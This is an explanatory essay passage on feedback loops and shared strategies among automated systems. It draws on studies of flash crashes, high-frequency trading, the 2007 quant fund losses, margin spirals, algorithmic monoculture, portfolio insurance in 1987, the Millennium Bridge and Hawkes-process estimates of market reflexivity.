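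About 12 of the 14.5 hours of disruption came after engineers had repaired the original fault. AWS says it will limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove and will slow incoming work when queues are long. These changes address the feedback loops as well as the bug.

AWS owned all of these systems, could read all of their code and had long experience of such failures, yet it still missed how its programs would interact. Separate owners who cannot read each other's code would probably find such interactions harder to predict, though this outage is not direct evidence of that.

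### Price spikes too fast for people

At AWS, people responded slowly but still in time to break the loops. In financial markets, some events are over before a person can notice them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event if the price moved at least ten times in the same direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8%, all within less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or at least a dozen per trading day. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that about a dozen a day were still occurring some years later, and that many market participants had stopped tracking them.

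For events that lasted longer than a second, sizes followed the power law researchers expect of share prices, in which large moves become rarer at a steady rate. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included events shorter than about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They point out that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in checkmate. They think that people drop out of the market at these speeds and leave it to programs, which must be simple to be fast, and that many programs then use the same few strategies and move the price together. The comparison with chess is suggestive at most, and because the data did not identify the traders, Johnson and colleagues invited other explanations.

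Several later explanations of mini flash crashes mostly involve one large order and too few shares to meet it. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 crashes from four volatile months. They attributed 68% of them to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader deal immediately on one exchange without searching the others for a better price. American rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so the rest of a large order could be filled at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better ones remained elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, a burst of 58 trades, 57 of them from such orders, pushed Goldman Sachs shares down by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds.

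Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, similarly found that in at least 60% of events, a single order caused the largest part of the price change. In the newest study, *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) examined 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a wave of speculative buying. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the largest price jumps came with small amounts of trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a brief shortage of shares on offer, regardless of who is trading.

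This evidence counts against escalation as the usual cause. If one order empties the market, the price can fall very fast without any program reacting to another. The evidence doesn't rule out feedback loops, though. Traders cancel offers just before many of these events, and some of the cancellations could be reactions to other programs. Henrichs and colleagues say that settling the question would take complete order records. Whatever causes the spikes, they happen too fast for a person to intervene.

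### Machines that outrun other machines

A faster program usually earns more than a slower one. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured this in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade. When news makes a standing offer out of date, the trader who posted it tries to cancel it before others can accept it. A typical large stock had about one such race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The economists estimated that removing these races, for example by handling orders in batches, would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

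None of this is escalation in the market itself, because the programs all react to the same news and the race ends when the first message arrives. Spending on speed does escalate. One firm's faster connection makes its rivals' connections too slow, so they buy faster ones, as in Richardson's arms race. Golub and colleagues mention a $300 million project for a transatlantic cable that would save five milliseconds. But people make those investments over months and years, and each firm can see how much it is spending.

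Differences in how often sellers can change their prices can also make prices higher. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), tracked what five online retailers charged for allergy drugs. Some retailers could change their prices every hour, another once a day and others once a week. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the hourly ones, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

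A small example shows why slower sellers might charge more. Suppose two retailers have no costs, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges $4 and earns $32. Now suppose one is slow, so the other always sees its price before responding. The fast retailer's most profitable price is $3 plus a quarter of the slow one's price. The slow retailer therefore knows that if it raises or cuts its price by $1, its rival will follow by 25 cents. Its best price is now $4.29, and the fast retailer charges $4.07. Customers pay more at both shops, and both retailers earn more than before, $33.15 for the fast one and $32.14 for the slow one.

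The retailers reach these prices without any agreement. Prices then stay there because the fast retailer follows only a quarter of each change, whereas the two booksellers' rules kept pushing prices up. Brown and MacKay estimated that pricing technology of this kind raised average prices in the market they studied by about 5%. Customers pay that extra amount for as long as the difference in speed lasts.

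## What happens when many systems share a strategy or a signal?

The retailers that Brown and MacKay studied kept prices up because their software differed in speed. Similar systems can also cause trouble. A group of independent decision-makers is usually fairly stable because their mistakes differ and mostly cancel out. The mistakes cancel out less when they all run the same software or read the same news.

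### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose that 100 companies each run a network defence that blocks harmless traffic on one day in 100. On average, one defence a day makes this mistake, whether or not the defences are related. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more defences make one on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the defences are identical and receive the same traffic, none of them makes a mistake on 99 days out of 100, and all of them do on the other day.

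Most real systems are somewhere between these extremes. Their correlation, ρ, is 0 if their actions are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Let N systems each take an action with variance σ², a measure of how widely the action varies around its mean, and let every pair have the same correlation. The variance of their total is N terms of σ², one for each system, plus N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each system paired with each of the others. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average action:

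[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not depend on N, so adding systems cannot bring the variance below ρσ². With 1,000 systems, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.0007 + 0.3 = 0.3007, compared with 0.001 for independent systems. The typical swing in the average (the square root of the variance) is therefore about 17 times as large. The average of these 1,000 systems is no steadier than the average of three or four independent ones.

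Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. At ρ = 0.01, the thousand systems are as steady as about 91 independent ones. Using the formula requires measuring ρ, as researchers have begun to do for language models. A value measured in quiet times may be too low for an emergency in which all the systems react to the same thing.

### How crowding raises the loop gain

The variance formula covers a single round of actions. When the systems also react to the result, their number affects the loop gain.

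Suppose that a fund's program sells 2 units of a share for every 1% fall in its price, and that each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01% (the price impact). One such fund turns a 1% fall into a further fall of 0.02%, which is too small to notice. Twenty funds with the same rule sell 40 units and lower the price by another 0.4%, so the gain is 0.4. Later rounds of selling add less and less, and the price ends up about 1.7% down. With sixty funds, the first round is 120 units, the gain is 1.2, and each round of selling is larger than the last.

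The threshold is 50 funds. The fiftieth fund installs the same program as the first, so a test of that program alone would give the same result as before. The total fall grows quickly as the number of funds approaches the threshold. An initial fall of 1% becomes 5% with 40 funds and 10% with 45.

The gain is lower when funds follow different strategies. If 15 of the 60 funds buy 2 units for every 1% fall instead of selling them, they absorb the sales of 15 others, and the gain drops from 1.2 to 0.6. The price impact of each sale matters as much as the number of funds. If the usual buyers withdraw and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.02%, 30 funds are enough for a gain of 1.2.

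### The quant funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States lost between 5% and 30% of their value. They were "quant" funds, which choose shares by computer model. Most were also market-neutral, meaning that they bet equal amounts on some shares rising and others falling, so that a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on them. The wider market was calm on the first two days of heavy losses.

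The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy as a stand-in. It bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better, with larger bets on shares further from the average. They ran it on the daily returns of US shares from 1995 to August 2007, using 3,724 shares in the final year.

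The strategy had become less profitable as more money went into funds of this type. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Funds typically made up for such declines by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo calculated that by 2006 a fund would have needed about $8 of positions for each $1 of its own capital to earn what it had earned in 1998 with $2. The table shows the strategy's returns at both levels of borrowing, beside those of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

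| Date | $2 of positions per $1 | $8 of positions per $1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The version that borrowed more lost over a quarter of its capital in three days and regained most of it on the fourth. A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost only about 2% to 6%, depending on how it resized them each day. Many funds cut their positions during the losses and so missed part of the recovery.

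Khandani and Lo's "unwind hypothesis" is that a large fund or a bank's trading desk, perhaps short of cash after losses on mortgage investments, closed a market-neutral portfolio in a hurry. It had to sell the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and buy back the shares it had bet against, which raised theirs. Any fund with the same positions lost on both sides. Some of these funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions.

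Many funds probably held the same positions, because they searched the same historical data for patterns and often used the same few commercial risk models. They could have lost money even if those patterns still worked. Khandani and Lo imagine several funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and bet against every share with an even one. If one fund closes its portfolio quickly, all the others lose money, even though the rule never had any economic meaning. In their simulation of August 1998, when Russia's default ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the strategy lost very little. They think this is because fewer firms then combined both kinds of investment, and market-neutral funds were smaller and borrowed less.

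A second paper with the same main title, by Khandani and Lo (2008), examined the timing more closely. It used about 805 million trades from July to September 2007 and five common formulas for picking shares, such as comparing a company's book value with its market price. If funds were closing portfolios built on such formulas, trading should have been unusually heavy in the shares the formulas ranked highest and lowest, as it was from late July. The formulas explained over 10% of the differences in trading between shares in early August, but always less than 5% before July. The simulations suggested a brief unwind from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m.

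The 2008 paper also suggests that price impact rose. Market makers stand ready to buy when others want to sell, and to sell when others want to buy. A five-minute version of the simulated strategy, which imitates a market maker, made money in July but lost money on every trading day from 6 to 13 August. Khandani and Lo infer that some real market makers lost money on the first two days and withdrew on 8 August, the five-minute version's worst day. Their withdrawal would have left fewer traders to absorb the sales, so each sale would have moved prices further.

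All of this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo had no record of any fund's positions, borrowing or trades. They could not tell whether a lender forced the first sale or a manager chose to reduce risk, and they called their hypotheses speculative. In 2007 they wrote that people inside the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted this because each participant may have seen only part of it.

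The sudden reversal on 10 August is good evidence that the losses came from selling pressure rather than lasting news about the companies. The evidence that the funds escalated one another's losses is weaker. The strategy's loss more than doubled between the first day and the second, which is consistent with escalation, but one very large seller that sped up on the second day could have produced the same figures. Calculating the gain would require separating the original sales from the sales made in response. It also isn't clear how much of the response was automatic, because computer models chose the shares but managers and lenders helped decide when to cut positions.

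### How a loss becomes a forced sale

A fund that loses money doesn't have to sell if it can afford to wait. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009) explain why funds that trade with borrowed money often can't wait. A lender accepts shares as security for a loan but lends less than their full price. The fund has to cover the difference, called the margin, from its own capital.

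For example, a fund with $10 million of capital and a margin of 10% can hold $100 million of shares. If their price falls by 2%, the fund loses $2 million. Its remaining $8 million supports only $80 million of shares at the same margin, and it still holds $98 million, so it has to sell $18 million, almost a fifth of its portfolio. The sale lowers the price further, which causes new losses and forces more sales. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this loop a loss spiral.

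Now suppose the fall also worries the lender, who raises the margin to 12.5%. The fund's $8 million then supports only $64 million of shares, so it has to sell $34 million. This is the margin spiral. If selling $10 million of these shares lowers their price by 1%, the fund's sales lower it by another 1.8% at the old margin and 3.4% at the new one. The gain for that round therefore rises from 0.9 to 1.7. Raising the margin is sensible for a single loan, but here it amplifies a disturbance that would otherwise have faded.

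Lenders sometimes provide negative feedback, which dampens a fall in prices. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a lender who knows that a price has fallen only because of a temporary rush of sellers can safely lower the margin, since the price is likely to recover. The spiral starts when lenders cannot tell a rush of sellers from bad news, and when large price moves today make them expect more tomorrow. The model can also have two equilibria, one with low margins and easy trading and one with high margins and hardly any trading. A small loss can then tip the market suddenly from the first into the second.

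Margins on contracts tied to the S&P 500 rose in the crises of 1987, 1990, 1998 and 2007. In October 1987 they went from $5,000 to $15,000 per contract. These increases fit the model but do not show how many of the later sales they caused. In 2007 the increases on these contracts came at the end of August and in late November, after the worst of the quant funds' losses. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite the quant funds as an example of prices driven by funding problems. The loss spiral, which works even at a fixed margin, would be enough to explain those losses.

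### Why safer parts can make a riskier whole

Each fund in August 2007 had a good reason to cut its positions. Banks likewise have a good reason to diversify, because it lowers each bank's own risk of failure. But banks that all diversify in the same way end up with much the same investments, which can make them fail together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), by Nicholas Beale and colleagues, studies this problem. The economist Wolf Wagner had made a similar argument in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010).

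Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan. In any year, each kind of loan independently has a 5% chance of losing 20% of its value, a 15% chance of losing 10%, and an 80% chance of losing nothing. A bank fails if it loses more than 12%.

If two banks each specialise in a different kind of loan, each fails only when its own loans lose 20%. If both banks split their money equally between the two kinds, a 20% loss on one kind costs them 10%, and they survive. They fail only if one kind loses 20% and the other loses at least 10%, but then they fail together.

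| | Each bank specialises | Both banks diversify |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 5% | 1.75% |
| Chance that both fail in the same year | 0.25% | 1.75% |

Diversifying makes each bank almost three times as safe but makes a double failure seven times as likely. Fewer banks fail overall when both diversify, so diversifying is worse only if losing both at once does more than about 6.3 times as much harm as losing one. That could well be true of banks, since customers of a failed bank need another one to turn to, but it probably wouldn't be true of two shops.

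Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes the result as a dilemma for regulators, because rules that make each bank safer may make the whole system more dangerous. A regulator who inspects banks one at a time would approve of both banks in the second column. The banks also have little reason to object, since each would have to accept more risk of its own to make a joint failure less likely.

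Khandani and Lo found the same conflict in hedge fund borrowing. If all the funds agreed to borrow less, a rush of forced sales would be less likely. But any one fund could earn more by borrowing more while the others held back, so the agreement would probably not last.

### When a better algorithm makes the result worse

In these examples, the similarity does harm only after something goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. They modeled two competing firms that screen candidates, each using either its own method or a more accurate algorithm available to both. They found that introducing the algorithm can lead both firms to an equilibrium that is worse for society than the previous one.

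A second opinion is more useful when it is independent. Suppose two firms each hire one person from a large pool that contains a single outstanding candidate. Each firm's staff rank this candidate first half the time, and the two staffs err independently. A hiring algorithm ranks the candidate first 70% of the time and far down the list otherwise. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first.

If both firms use their own staff, the first hires the outstanding candidate half the time. When it fails, the second has another 50% chance, so one of them succeeds 75% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the first succeeds 70% of the time. When it fails, the second fails too because it uses the same list, so the chance that one of them succeeds stays at 70%.

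| Methods used | Firm A's chance | Firm B's chance | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its own staff | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Firms A and B each do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with a lower chance than they started with. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey slower. The best outcome in the example has one firm using each method, but neither firm wants to go without the algorithm.

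The loss depends partly on the algorithm's accuracy. If the algorithm were right 80% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models many firms, each hiring one candidate, and finds a limit on the total value lost when each firm chooses its method in its own interest. An applicant whom the algorithm misjudges may still be rejected by every employer, a concern that Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention.

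This model explains how systems with different owners come to share their errors without anyone planning it. Each owner picks the most accurate product on sale, and no one is responsible for keeping the systems' errors independent. The model does not include escalation, since neither firm reacts to the other's hire with a larger one.

### One signal with many readers

Systems with different rules can still act together if they respond to the same signal. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, briefly cutting the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by roughly $136 billion. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

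A trader who doubted the message still had a reason to sell, because other traders might believe it. Morris and Shin (2002) analysed this kind of reasoning in *Social Value of Public Information*. In their model, many people each choose an action, which they want to be close both to the true state of the world and to what everyone else does. The weight on matching the others is r, a number between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also sees a private one. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, written α for the public signal and β for each private one.

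A person who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). With equal precision, α = β = 1, that is 0.5. In Morris and Shin's equilibrium, the weight is

α/(α + β(1 − r))

With r = 0.8, this is 1/1.2, or 0.83. The public signal is a better guide to what other people will do because they have all seen it too, though it is no more accurate than before.

The weight reaches 0.83 through a feedback loop in people's reasoning. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5. Each person realises that the others are relying on the public signal and raises the weight to 0.7. Each then realises that the others have done the same and raises it to 0.78, then to 0.81 and eventually to 0.83. Each correction is 0.4 times the previous one, so the loop gain is 0.4 and the process settles. The higher weight still leaves everyone more exposed to errors in the public signal. If that signal is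 wrong by 10 units, the average action is wrong by 8.3 instead of 5.

As in the variance formula, adding people does not help, because private errors cancel in a large group but everyone shares the same public error. Morris and Shin calculate that if the aim were to get the average action right, a group of n people should give the public signal a weight of only α/(α + nβ). With 1,000 people and equally precise public and private signals, that weight is about 0.001. They note that this result depends on private errors being independent, and in practice private signals often draw on the same sources.

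The result depends on people wanting to match one another. Morris and Shin find that when people gain by acting differently from the rest, they rely too much on their private signals instead. An example is firms that each prefer to produce more when their rivals produce less. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) likewise finds, in a broader class of models, that a motive to match others makes actions more sensitive to public information and makes their total more volatile.

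Morris and Shin also showed that a more precise public signal can leave people worse off, which many readers took as a case against openness by central banks. Svensson (2006) objected that the model supports the opposite conclusion. More precision does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is at most one eighth, so the public signal would have to be less than an eighth as precise as each person's private one. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any private forecaster.

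In the worked case, people rely too heavily on the public signal but are still better off with it. Their average squared error is 1 with only private signals and 0.72 with both, though it would be 0.5 if they weighted the two equally. Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions but added that a public signal may have to be quite precise before publishing it helps. At r = 0.8, a public signal less than 60% as precise as the private ones leaves people worse off than no public signal. The paper also gives an example in which public and private signals share an error and a more precise public signal can do more harm. James and Lawler (2007) found that, in their version of the model, publishing the central bank's information is always undesirable if the bank also acts on it directly.

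Svensson's objection is strong for central banks, but it's less clear that it applies to the false tweet. These models all assume that signals vary around the truth by a familiar amount. A news agency's account is almost always right, but completely wrong once hackers control it. Traders act reasonably in relying on it, and the more reliable it has been, the more of them will follow it when it fails.

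The fall in April 2013 was mainly a shared shock. Prices recovered soon after the denials, so any feedback did not sustain the selling for long. Index figures cannot show how many programs sold because of the message and how many sold because prices were falling. The distinction matters because traders produce the price signal themselves, unlike a tweet. Morris and colleagues describe a similar problem for central banks. A bank that shapes the market's beliefs and then looks to the market for information may find only its own views there.

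## What if the systems' own actions make the signal they follow?

Traders' own orders set a share's price, so a program that treats a falling price as bad news may only be reacting to sales by other programs that responded to the price a moment earlier.

### Soros's reflexivity

The investor George Soros uses the term "reflexivity" for this two-way influence between beliefs and the situation they concern. He introduced the idea to a wide audience in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and restated it in a 2013 essay for the *Journal of Economic Methodology*. In his account, people's thinking has a cognitive function, to understand their situation, and a manipulative function, to change it to their advantage. If only the cognitive function operated, people could check their beliefs against the facts. When both operate at once, the facts partly depend on what people did because of their beliefs,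 so they no longer provide an independent check. For example, people's beliefs about rain don't affect whether it falls, but telling someone "I love you" may change their feelings, and their response may change how true the statement is.

Soros's simplest financial example is a property boom. Banks lend against the value of houses as though lending had no effect on that value. Easier credit raises house prices, fewer borrowers default, and the banks conclude that lending is safe and relax their standards. Their figures are accurate but partly result from their own lending. When lending shrinks, the process reverses, usually faster, because borrowers have to sell.

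Feedback between beliefs and events can also be negative, when events correct a mistaken belief. Soros thinks that negative feedback is more common but that positive feedback causes the big moves. He expects positive feedback to end eventually, because beliefs move so far from reality that people have to notice.

A common criticism is that all this is obvious. Soros partly agrees, and credits earlier versions of the idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes, the sociologist Robert Merton and the philosopher Karl Popper, who was his tutor. He defends the idea's importance rather than its originality, arguing that economists built their main theories by leaving the obvious out, for instance by assuming that people's forecasts contain no systematic errors.

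The criticism that reflexivity is untestable is harder to answer, because the theory lacked a measurable quantity. It predicts that a boom will reverse but not when, and researchers can only infer people's beliefs from what they say and do. Soros concedes that his theory fails Popper's test of a science, but adds that the theory of efficient markets fails it too. He argues that his own theory explains and predicts events better, and cites his record as an investor. That record is weak evidence, since luck or other skills could also explain it.

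Soros limits reflexivity to situations with "thinking participants" and leaves open whether a stock-trading program is one. A feedback loop can form either way, because a program that estimates a share's value from recent prices and then trades on the estimate performs both functions.

### Prices that force a sale

In *Endogenous Risk*, the economists Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish between external shocks to a system and shocks that the system generates or amplifies itself. The second kind, endogenous risk, appears wherever people's reactions to their surroundings also change those surroundings. Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk models to betting on roulette, where the bets don't affect the wheel, and think that a market in distress is closer to poker.

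Traders learn from prices, but price changes also force some of them to trade. Many banks limit their value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose on a bad day. Suppose a bank's limit is $10 million and its model estimates that shares could lose 5% on a bad day, so the bank can hold $200 million of shares. After a few turbulent days the model's estimate rises to 8%. The bank can now hold only $125 million and has to sell $75 million, even if its managers think shares are cheap. The bank's own limit forces this sale, rather than a lender as in a margin spiral. If other banks hold similar shares and use similar models, they sell too, which makes prices more turbulent and raises everyone's estimates again.

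Regulators have sometimes relaxed such rules to avoid forced sales. British life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

*Endogenous Risk* uses portfolio insurance, a popular strategy in the 1980s, as its main example of a trading rule whose trades reinforce the price moves it responds to. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, which protects against a fall. Exchanges offered options only for short periods, so funds that wanted longer protection used portfolio insurance to imitate a put option by trading the shares themselves.

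The strategy depends on the option's delta, the change in its price when the share price rises by $1. A put gains value as the share price falls, so its delta is negative, and it moves closer to −1 the further the price falls. Suppose a fund owns a million shares at $100 each, and the put it wants to copy has a delta of −0.33. The fund sells 330,000 shares and keeps the cash. If the price drops to $95, the delta might become −0.47, so the fund sells another 140,000. If the price then returns to $100, the fund buys those 140,000 back at $5 more per share than it sold them for, losing $700,000. The fund takes losses like this instead of paying the fee for a real option.

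Danielsson and Shin summarize the strategy as "sell cheap, buy dear". It works for a single fund because other traders will usually buy what it sells at close to the last price, but much less well if many funds want to sell at once.

By October 1987, funds managed about $100 billion under formal programs of this kind, roughly 3% of the value of the US stock market. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, share prices fell by about 10%. The programs required about $12 billion of sales, but the funds had made only about $4 billion by the weekend. Many funds adjusted their holdings just once a day, at the opening, using the previous day's closing prices. The remaining $8 billion of sales had still not been made when the market opened on Monday 19 October. There were so few buyers that trading in many shares broke down, and prices fell by more than a fifth that day.

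Sales of $12 billion after a 10% fall work out to roughly $1.2 billion for each 1%. The loop gain would have reached 1 only if selling $1.2 billion of shares, less than 0.04% of the market, had lowered prices by another 1%. That seems unlikely in a market with plenty of buyers, so the formal programs probably could not have caused a runaway fall alone. But other investors followed cruder versions of the same rule, such as standing orders to sell below a set price, and Danielsson and Shin think these added considerably to the selling. The delay also turned three days of moderate sales into a rush on Monday morning, and the shortage of buyers increased the price impact of each sale. The Brady Commission, the official inquiry, attributed the size and speed of the crash to portfolio insurance and similar techniques, but the arithmetic suggests that portfolio insurance contributed to the crash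 rather than causing it alone.

### The Millennium Bridge

Danielsson and Shin open their paper with the example of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge. When thousands of people crossed it on its opening day, 10 June 2000, it swayed from side to side so violently that some clung to the rails. The bridge then stayed closed for over 18 months. Its engineers knew that a crowd walking in step could make a bridge sway, but a thousand strangers seemed very unlikely to walk in step. In Danielsson and Shin's explanation, a gust of wind moves the bridge and everyone adjusts their balance at the same moment, which pushes the bridge further. They argue that the whole crowd is certain to end up walking in step sooner or later.

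Later research suggests that the comparison with banks reverses cause and effect. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) reviewed reports of about 30 bridges that swayed under crowds and found little sign that people had walked in step. The most definitive study it cites estimated that only 20% of the crowd did. Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge swayed in two ways at once, and neither matched the average walking pace.

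Belykh and colleagues explain how people who ignore one another can still make a bridge sway. Suppose that two walkers put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing the bridge to the left and the other pushing it equally hard to the right. If the bridge moves left, the leg that pushes right becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the leg that pushes left leans further and pushes more. The two forces no longer cancel, and the difference pushes the bridge in the direction it is already moving.

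Each walker therefore cancels a little of the bridge's damping, the friction that normally makes a sway die out. If c₀ is the bridge's own damping and σ is the average contribution of one walker, N walkers leave it with

c₀ + Nσ

Since σ is usually negative, the total damping falls as the crowd grows. It reaches zero at N = −c₀/σ, and above that number any small sway grows. In tests, the bridge's engineers found a threshold of 156 people, so each walker cancelled about 1/156 of the bridge's damping. People can fall into step afterwards, as they adjust to a bridge that is already moving, and this can strengthen or weaken the sway.

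In three computer models, including one that strongly favoured synchronised walking, negative damping always started the sway. Yet *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations*, published in 2025, still attributes the sway in London to synchronised walking, the older explanation.

Feedback can therefore make a system unstable even when its members do not act together. In a large crowd, steps to the left and right mostly cancel, leaving the walkers' average response to the sway, which pushes in the direction of the sway. Similarly, a hundred funds could use different rules and trade at different times and still have a loop gain above 1, as long as a fall in price makes them sell more than they buy on average. A regulator who only checked whether their programs traded at the same moment would miss the danger. The comparison between walkers and funds is still an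 analogy. Belykh and colleagues suggest that economic cycles might work in a similar way, but they don't test the idea on economic data.

### Counting the events that trigger other events

Seismologists face a similar problem when they try to tell an earthquake from the aftershock of an earlier one. The statistician Alan Hawkes described a model for such events in 1971. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily makes further events more likely:

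λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t, and μ is the background rate of events that arrive from outside. The sum covers all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The kernel φ gives the amount by which an event raises the rate after a given delay. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of events that one event directly triggers.

If n is below 1 and the background is steady, n is also the share of all events that other events triggered. An event from outside triggers n events on average, those trigger n² more, and so on. The triggered events add up to

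n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n)

With a branching ratio of n, each outside event leads on average to n/(1 − n) others, making 1/(1 − n) events in all. The share of events triggered by other events is therefore n. For example, if n is 0.8, each outside event leads on average to four others, which are 80% of the five. The branching ratio is thus the loop gain for the number of events, but it doesn't measure their size.

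Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, used this model to quantify Soros's idea. They studied E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 index that trade almost around the clock. They treated each change in the mid-price, the average of the best buying and selling prices, as an event, and used 24.3 million events from regular trading hours between January 1998 and August 2010. They fitted the model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, assuming that an event's influence fades exponentially.

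The branching ratio was about 0.3 until the middle of 2000, rose to 0.6 by late 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. Filimonov and Sornette concluded that most price changes, by a large margin, were now triggered by earlier ones. They linked the increase to automated trading, which grew rapidly over the same years. More trading alone does not explain the increase, because when they kept the number of price changes per day but scattered them at random times, the estimated ratios were far lower than those from the real data.

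They also compared two days in spring 2010 with similar price falls. On 27 April, when a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, n did not change noticeably. During the flash crash of 6 May, n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95.

In this model, however, "triggered" means only that one event tends to follow another, whatever the reason. A trader who splits a large order into many small ones also produces a cluster of price changes, even if nobody else reacts. The branching ratio includes such clusters along with real reactions between programs.

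### The dispute over how close markets are to the edge

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud's *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found that n had been close to 1 all along. They fitted the model to two months at a time and used a kernel with a long memory, which let an event trigger others hours or days later. In their view, automated trading made the reactions faster but not more numerous. A 30-minute window therefore captured more of the reactions in 2010 than in 1998, when many came too late.

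Hardiman and colleagues tested this with simulated markets in which n was exactly 1 in every year and only the speed of reaction changed. Filimonov and Sornette's method gave estimates of n that were below 1 and rose steadily, much as they had in the real data.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied the same year in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, showing that longer periods create the opposite error. They simulated independent events, for which the true n is 0, but changed the average rate from time to time. The fitted n came out close to 1. A market that is busy in the morning and quiet at lunch has clusters of events even if none of them triggers another, and fitting a model with a steady background rate makes these clusters look like feedback. A few unusually long gaps between events also raise the fitted n when the kernel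 has a long memory.

Short windows therefore tend to miss real feedback, and long ones tend to show feedback that isn't there. In *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*, Lallouache and Challet (2014) used euro–dollar trades from early 2012 to find the longest period the model could describe. The model passed their statistical tests for single hours and did fairly well for single days, but it failed for two consecutive days taken together. They estimated n at about 0.8.

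Another solution is to let the background rate change during the day. Wehrli and Sornette (2022) did this in *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks* and found an n of about 0.8 for the E-mini contract in 2019 and 0.6 for the euro–dollar rate in 2016. Feedback would then multiply outside disturbances by 1/(1 − n), which is about 5 in the first market and 2.5 in the second. After the Brexit referendum of June 2016, the part of the euro–dollar rate's movement that they attributed to outside causes rose about fivefold, while the share due to feedback hardly changed, which makes sense because there was real news that day.

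These studies are evidence against the claim that markets always sit at the critical value of 1, but not against strong feedback. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of market data from Chicago, goes further and treats a fitted n of exactly 1 as a sign of a shifting background, a wrong kernel or a numerical problem. However, *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) finds that a short-term electricity market is close to critical, with almost no difference between calm and stressed periods, so n would not be much use as a warning there.

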